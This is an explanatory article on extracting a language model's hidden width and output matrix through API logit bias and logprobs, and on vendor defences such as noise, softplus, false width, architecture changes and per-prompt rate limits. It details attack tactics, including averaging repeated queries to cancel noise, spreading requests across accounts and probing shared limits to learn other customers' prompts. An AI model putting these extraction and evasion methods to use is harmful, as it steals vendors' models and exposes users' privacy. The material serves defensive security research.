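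In the toy model, banning D removes its exponential from the softmax total, which raises C's probability from 59.2% to 61.0%. The ratio of the old probability to the new one is 0.9705, so D's original probability is 1 − 0.9705 = 0.0295. A tester could recover every token's probability this way, with one request per token. Carlini and colleagues use the same calculation with a bias of −1 instead of an infinitely negative one.

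If the API returns no logprobs, a block-list reveals much less. The tester can ban the top token to see the second, then ban both to see the third. This gives the order of the tokens but not the gaps between their logits, and rank measurements need those gaps.

### Separating logit bias from logprobs

Carlini and colleagues' third proposal is to reject any request that uses both settings. They compare it to OpenAI's earlier rule about echo. A customer who needs a biased answer and a confidence score can still send two requests, at twice the price.

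OpenAI chose a milder version, which accepts both settings but calculates the logprobs as if there were no bias. This avoids a second request, but it hurts customers who use bias to compare a fixed set of answers. Suppose a classifier may answer only A or D. With a large bias on both, the old toy API would have listed A at 73% and D at 27%, the comparison the customer wants. The new one lists C and B, which aren't allowed answers. The allowed answers are more likely to appear in a list of 20 logprobs, and the customer can then rescale their probabilities. Very unlikely answers are still left off.

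A vendor that copies this design must be careful with the logprob it reports for the emitted token. If a bias of 100 forces the model to emit D and the API reports D's unbiased logprob of −3.524, the tester learns D's exact score from one request. This would take about a quarter as many requests as balanced biases. OpenAI appears to have avoided this mistake, since *Better Language Model Inversion* describes a search over many requests for the same number, which would be unnecessary if the API reported it directly.

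### Limits, detection and other settings

Vendors could also keep logit bias and limit how often a customer uses it on the same prompt. Measuring a model's width *h* takes more than *h* scores per prompt, and each biased request reveals at most five, so Carlini and colleagues suggest capping these requests at a fifth of a chosen width. For a width of 4,096, a customer could send 819 biased requests per prompt and learn 4,095 scores, too few to detect that width. If the API returned 20 logprobs that responded to the bias, the limit would fall to 204. The vendor would also have to count every position in the output, since a request that forces the model to repeat a token covers a new prompt at each step.

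Carlini and colleagues see serious problems with limiting logit-bias requests. The limit can't depend on the model's true width, because anyone could then work out the width from the limit. The vendor also has to record every such request and pool the records across customers, because an attacker can open many accounts. Pooling everyone's prompts creates a privacy risk.

Vendors could instead look for the attack's query pattern, which is the same short prompt sent thousands of times with different biases. Few legitimate programs would do this. But Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have often defeated similar detectors for other attacks on machine learning systems. OpenAI also asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each of their users so that it can trace abuse. This won't help much when the attacker is the developer, who chooses the identifiers.

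Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings could also leak logits, including temperature and top-k sampling, which restricts the model to its *k* most likely tokens. A tester could count how often each token appears. In the toy model, C appears 20 times as often as D at a temperature of 1 and 4.5 times as often at a temperature of 2. Multiplying the natural logarithm of each ratio by the temperature gives a logit gap of 3 in both cases.

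Counting is slow, however, and takes around 360,000 samples at a temperature of 1 to find this gap to within about 0.01, while a search with a biased token needs 14 requests. OpenAI also caps the temperature at 2, which keeps very unlikely tokens rare in the samples. Vendors that remove logit bias should examine their repetition penalties. OpenAI lets customers set these from −2 to 2, and a negative penalty makes tokens that have already appeared more likely, so it can act as a crude bias.

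## Defences that alter the outputs or the model

A vendor that wants to keep offering logprobs and logit bias can change the scores it returns, change the model's last layer, or limit how often customers can query the same prompt. Several of these defences conceal the model's hidden dimension, but most make the scores less useful or the model more expensive.

### Adding noise to the logits

The attack works because the tokens' logits obey exact linear rules, such as D = 2A − B in the toy model. If the vendor adds a random number to every logit, the rules hold only approximately, and each output gains a component outside the output space. With enough noise, these components become as strong as the real directions, and the drop in the singular values disappears.

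In a preliminary test of how noise affects the recovered matrix, Carlini and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the logits they had recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, then extracted *W* again at each noise level. For GPT-2 they compared the result with the true matrix. For ada and babbage they compared it with their own noise-free extraction, which measures how much the noise changed the result but not its full error. They didn't measure how the noise affected the models' answers, so a vendor can't use the test to judge how much noise its model can tolerate.

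Khilar added noise to the outputs of a toy network with a hidden dimension of 64 and logits of a typical size of 1:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Measured width | 64th singular value ÷ 65th | RMS error in *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.000032 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.0029 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

The attack recovered the correct width even when the noise added to the logits was as large as the logits themselves, while the error in the recovered weights *W* grew in proportion to the noise. Finding the width only requires a visible drop in the singular values, but any noise changes the recovered weights. A vendor can therefore make the recovered weights less accurate with far less noise than it needs to hide the width. An attacker can partly undo this by collecting more outputs, because noise that differs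 between prompts tends to cancel.

The width of a large model should be easier to hide than Khilar's toy example suggests. A real model's logits are spread over *h* directions, where *h* is the width, so each direction is weaker in a wider model. With *n* outputs, *l* tokens, and logits and noise both of size 1, an average real direction has a singular value of about √(*n* · *l* / *h*), and the strongest noise direction reaches about √*n* + √*l*. For 10,000 outputs, 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, both are about 280. The weaker real directions would fall below the noise, and the drop in singular values that reveals the width would vanish.

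Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tested a model with these dimensions, Mistral-7B, using 10,000 prompts of two random tokens each. In one series of tests, they added a constant to the scores of a random half of the tokens. With a constant of 0.1, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096, the model's width. With 0.5, the curve only bent there, and with 1 or 2 it no longer showed the width.

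Logits from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come in steps of 0.125 between 16 and 32, and rounding to these steps causes errors with a standard deviation of about 0.036. This is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.05 caused by adding 0.1 to the logits of half the tokens, which did not hide Mistral-7B's width. If the newer models have similar singular values, their coarse number format probably doesn't hide their width either.

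### Why the noise has to repeat

If the API draws new noise for every request, an attacker can send each prompt *k* times and average the responses, which divides the noise by √*k*. Boyle and colleagues added 2 to a random half of the tokens, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 1, and found that this protection failed at around 40 repeats. Averaging 40 responses reduces the standard deviation to 0.16, which is within the range where their single-response tests still showed some sign of the model's width.

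Averaging the answers to repeated queries also weakens noise in other kinds of model. *ADAGE* (2025) defends graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as the users of a social network. Repeating each query 200 times did not help the attacker but 1,000 times did, though even 2,000 repeats did not fully cancel the defence. The proposed remedy is to add the same noise each time a query is repeated.

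The noise must still differ between prompts. Suppose the toy API added 1 to C's logit in every output. An attacker could subtract one output from all the others, which would cancel the added 1 and restore the rule C = A + B. Fixed noise can raise the rank by one, although Boyle and colleagues write that it leaves the rank unchanged. The subtraction removes this increase.

Boyle and colleagues adapt a text-watermarking technique in which a vendor uses the last few tokens to choose which next tokens get a small bonus, so that it can later recognize its own text. Choosing the noise this way would fail, because an attacker could end every prompt with the same few tokens and get the same noise each time. Boyle and colleagues instead generate the noise by feeding the model's final hidden vector and a secret key into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Repeating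 a prompt therefore gives the same noise, while the noise for different prompts is unrelated.

Deriving the noise from the hidden vector could cause problems in a real service, because a pseudorandom function gives an unrelated result if even one digit of its input changes. If several copies of a model compute slightly different hidden vectors, as Finlayson and colleagues suspected was happening at OpenAI, each copy adds different noise, and an attacker can reduce it by averaging across copies. Boyle and colleagues mention deriving the noise from the whole prompt instead, which would avoid this problem.

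They also tested their own defence by averaging 50 sets of outputs, each from different prompts, and the width stayed hidden. This is a weak test, because averaging outputs from different prompts shrinks the real variation along with the noise. An attacker would do better to stack all 500,000 outputs in one matrix. Independent noise has no preferred direction, so with enough outputs its singular values settle at nearly the same level, and those of the real directions stand out above it. This would take 50 times as many prompts as the basic attack, but it suggests that repeated noise makes the width harder to measure, but not impossible.

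### The cost to text and scores

Boyle and colleagues measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and with perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated text is under a larger model. Lower perplexity is better. The table also gives the share of probability that the change moved between tokens, averaged over 10,000 prompts.

| Change to Mistral-7B's logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Probability moved | Width |
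|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 0% | Found |
| Add 1 to 25% of tokens | 54.6% | 3.73 | 18% | Hidden |
| Gaussian noise on 25% | 55.3% | 3.58 | 14% | Hidden |
| Add 2 to 50% | 49.3% | 4.49 | 34% | Hidden |
| Add 3 to 10% | 44.8% | 6.43 | 47% | Hidden |
| Softplus only | 57.8% | 3.26 | 48% | Found |
| Softplus, then add 1 to 25% | 56.7% | 3.35 | 50% | Roughly found |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on 25% | 56.6% | 3.37 | 50% | Hidden |

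The smallest amount of plain noise that hid the model's width lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 percentage points. GPT-2 degraded more. Adding 1 to the scores of 25% of the tokens raised its perplexity from 19.3 to 20.6, and adding 3 to the scores of 10% raised it to 66.7.

The vendor can't avoid this drawback by adding noise only to the returned logprobs and generating text from the original logits. Customers who can bias tokens can recover the original scores from the emitted tokens, so the noise has to affect the model's choices as well.

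The last three rows use softplus, which replaces each logit *x* with log(1 + exp(*x*)). It preserves the order of the tokens, and the researchers hoped that stretching the logits first would make the noise less likely to reorder them. When softmax takes the exponential of each new score, the result is 1 + exp(*x*), so softplus adds 1 to every exponential. In the toy model, the exponentials become 3.72, 8.39, 21.09, 2 and 3.72. C's probability falls from 59.2% to 54.2%, and D's rises from 2.9% to 5.1%.

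Applying softplus to the scores makes them nonlinear, which raises their rank, but an attacker who sees the new scores can reverse softplus exactly. Adding a constant to some scores afterwards didn't prevent this. If the constant is negative, the attacker can estimate it from the most negative score, because softplus never returns a negative number, and then remove it. With a positive constant, a different correction gave a width of about 3,600 in one setting. Adding Gaussian noise after softplus withstood every attack the researchers tried.

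The good text scores for softplus are misleading for a vendor that wants to sell useful logprobs. MMLU depends mainly on which answer ranks first, and the researchers generated the texts for the perplexity test at a temperature of 0.1, where the top token is nearly always chosen. But the probabilities changed a great deal. Softplus adds one to each token's exponentiated logit, which totals 32,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as much as the exponential of a logit of 10.4. The researchers also multiply the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4 first, which instead favors the top tokens. With either effect, a developer who accepts an answer only above 90% probability would be using numbers that no longer reflect the model's confidence.

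Multiplying the logits by random factors between 1 and 11 damaged the text without hiding the model's width. Sorting Gaussian noise so that the highest-scoring token got the largest value also failed, because the singular values of the sorted noise alone revealed the width. The order of the tokens by score evidently contains enough information about the model to reveal its width.

A vendor can stop one smaller leak, the common shift of the logits, without adding noise. Chen and Gong, who recovered this shift through rounding, recommend subtracting the highest logit from every logit before adding the customer's bias. Suppose C and D have logits of 8 and 5 in one version of the toy model and 7.9 and 4.9 in another. After the subtraction, both versions have 0 and −3, so the customer can't distinguish them with any bias. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference they had observed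 and left the emitted tokens unchanged under the random biases they tried. It hides only the shift, so the width and the rest of *W* remain exposed.

### Making the model look wider

Carlini and colleagues also propose misleading the attacker about the width. The vendor adds extra columns to *W* after training, perpendicular to the original ones, and appends the same number of random values to the hidden vector each time the model runs. With 256 extra columns, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

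In the toy model, a column with the entries −1, −1, 1, 0 and 0 for A to E is perpendicular to both existing columns. If the vendor multiplies it by 0.1 and the random value is 0.5, the logits for the hidden vector (1, 2) become 0.95, 1.95, 3.05, 0 and 1. C's probability rises only from 59.2% to 61.3%, but D's logit no longer equals twice A's minus B's, and the outputs for several prompts span three directions instead of two.

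The vendor has to make the new columns strong enough to avoid a second drop in the singular values, which would reveal the true width, but not so strong that they change the model's predictions. The method needs no retraining and little extra computation. It can only make a model look wider, so an attacker who suspects it still learns an upper limit on the true width.

An attacker may also be able to separate the false directions from the real ones. If the random values change with every request, averaging the outputs of repeated requests shrinks the false directions and leaves the real ones. Deriving the values from the prompt would prevent this, but two nearly identical prompts would have similar hidden vectors and unrelated random values. The difference between their outputs would lie mostly in the false directions, so many such pairs could reveal them. Carlini and colleagues didn't report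 testing either attack.

### Removing the bottleneck

The vendor could instead change the model's architecture, because the attack requires the hidden dimension *h* to be smaller than the vocabulary size *l*. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the last matrix with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands the hidden vector to *t* numbers, where *t* is larger than *l*, and the second produces the logits. The logits can then span all *l* dimensions, so their rank gives only the vocabulary size, which is usually public.

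The second matrix has more than *l*² entries. For LLaMA 7B's vocabulary of 32,000, that is over a billion weights, about eight times as many as the current output matrix. For a vocabulary of 100,000, it is over 10 billion weights, more than LLaMA 7B has in total.

A smaller *t*, between *h* and *l*, would take less compute and still hide *h* from the basic attack. The attacker would instead measure *t* and recover the new last matrix, up to the usual ambiguity. Khilar's toy experiments suggest that estimating the dimension within small neighborhoods of outputs could still reveal *h*, though this would be much harder at a width of thousands.

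The mixture of softmaxes that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017 also removes the limit on rank. As *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024) describes, the model computes several hidden vectors for each prompt, turns each one into a full set of probabilities with the same *W*, and averages them with weights that also depend on the prompt. Averaging the toy probabilities for the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally gives logprobs of −2.18 for A, −2.00 for B and −1.55 for D. The rule D = 2A − B no longer holds, because it would give −2.36 for D. The model has to multiply by *W* once for every softmax in the mixture.

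Finlayson and colleagues point to existing models that have no bottleneck because they read and write bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 values, far fewer than the hidden dimension of a large model, so the outputs fill the whole space and reveal nothing about *W*. They call this the most expensive option, since the vendor has to train a new model, but add that it would fix problems caused by splitting text into tokens. One drawback is that the model takes several steps to write each word.

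These designs do not hide the scores. A byte model has only 256 scores per output, so an attacker who can see five logprobs per request can collect them all in about 64 requests. For models with large vocabularies, removing the bottleneck does stop the attacker from filling in the rest of a new output from about *h* scores.

Developers may have other reasons to change the last layer. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), the bottleneck limits what a model can express and hampers training, because it compresses the error signal for the whole vocabulary into *h* dimensions. But *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the limit on what a model can express does not, in theory, affect greedy decoding, so the gain in quality may be modest.

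### Rate limits and query detection

A limit on biased requests per prompt leaves the scores and the model unchanged. It works because each new prompt produces a new hidden vector, so an attacker can't replace one prompt's missing scores by querying another.

If the vendor set the limit at a fifth of each model's width, a tester could estimate the width by sending requests for one prompt until the API refused one, then multiplying the number of accepted requests by five. For example, 307 accepted requests would give 1,535 and suggest a width of 1,536. Using the same limit for every model avoids this, but the limit must then be low enough to protect the narrowest model. A limit of 819 would protect a model of width 4,096 but fully expose babbage-002, whose width is 1,536.

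Limiting the number of differently biased requests per prompt works better when the bias no longer affects the logprobs. Searching on emitted tokens takes about 3.7 requests per score, so with a limit of 1,000 requests an attacker would get only about 270 scores per prompt, too few to measure the hidden dimension of any but very small models. Few ordinary customers would reach that limit. Chen and Gong needed about 14,300 token decisions per prompt to extract the output matrix of a model with a hidden dimension of only 64, because they searched for each of the 512 tokens separately.

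If the API returns five biased logprobs per request, four accounts limited to 307 requests each can together collect 4,097 scores for one prompt. The vendor therefore has to count requests for each prompt across all its customers.

This shared count can reveal what other customers have asked, even if the vendor stores only hashes of the prompts. Anyone who guesses a prompt can send it and see how much of the allowance remains. If some is missing, another customer has sent the same prompt. An attacker could also use up the allowance for a common prompt and stop everyone else from using it.

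Suspicious queries may be easier to detect here than in the settings where researchers have defeated such detectors. Attackers trying to fool an image classifier can disguise their queries by altering the images. Someone measuring a model's width has less freedom, because all the scores in an output must come from exactly the same context. The attacker also has to bias thousands of different tokens in that context, while a customer who bans a fixed list of words keeps biasing the same ones. Counting distinct biased tokens might therefore distinguish attackers from customers better than counting requests. Attackers could still spread the tokens across accounts, so this defence too requires the vendor to pool its records.

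### What each option protects

The table compares the options against the known attacks. "Full outputs" means the complete list of scores for a prompt.

| Option | Width | Output matrix | Full outputs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | Exposed | Blurred | Blurred | More outputs sharpen the matrix |
| Strong noise, new for each request | Hidden until averaged | Blurred until averaged | Blurred until averaged | Worse text, inconsistent answers |
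| Strong noise, fixed for each prompt | Hidden in tests | Blurred | Blurred | Worse text; many prompts may reveal the width |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise | Hidden in tests | Untested | Distorted | Unreliable probabilities |
| Subtracting the highest logit | Exposed | Only column averages hidden | Only common shift hidden | Very narrow protection |
| False width | Overstated | Mixed with false columns | Nearly unchanged | Attackers may find the false columns |
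| Nonlinear layer wider than the vocabulary | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed, without the shortcut | Billions of extra weights |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Hidden | Hidden from this attack | Exposed, without the shortcut | Several times the work in the last layer |
| Byte-level model | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed and cheap to collect | Training a new model |
| Limit per prompt, pooled across accounts | Hidden if above the limit | Hidden if the width is above the limit | Hidden | Loss of privacy |
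| Query detection | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Evasion, loss of privacy |
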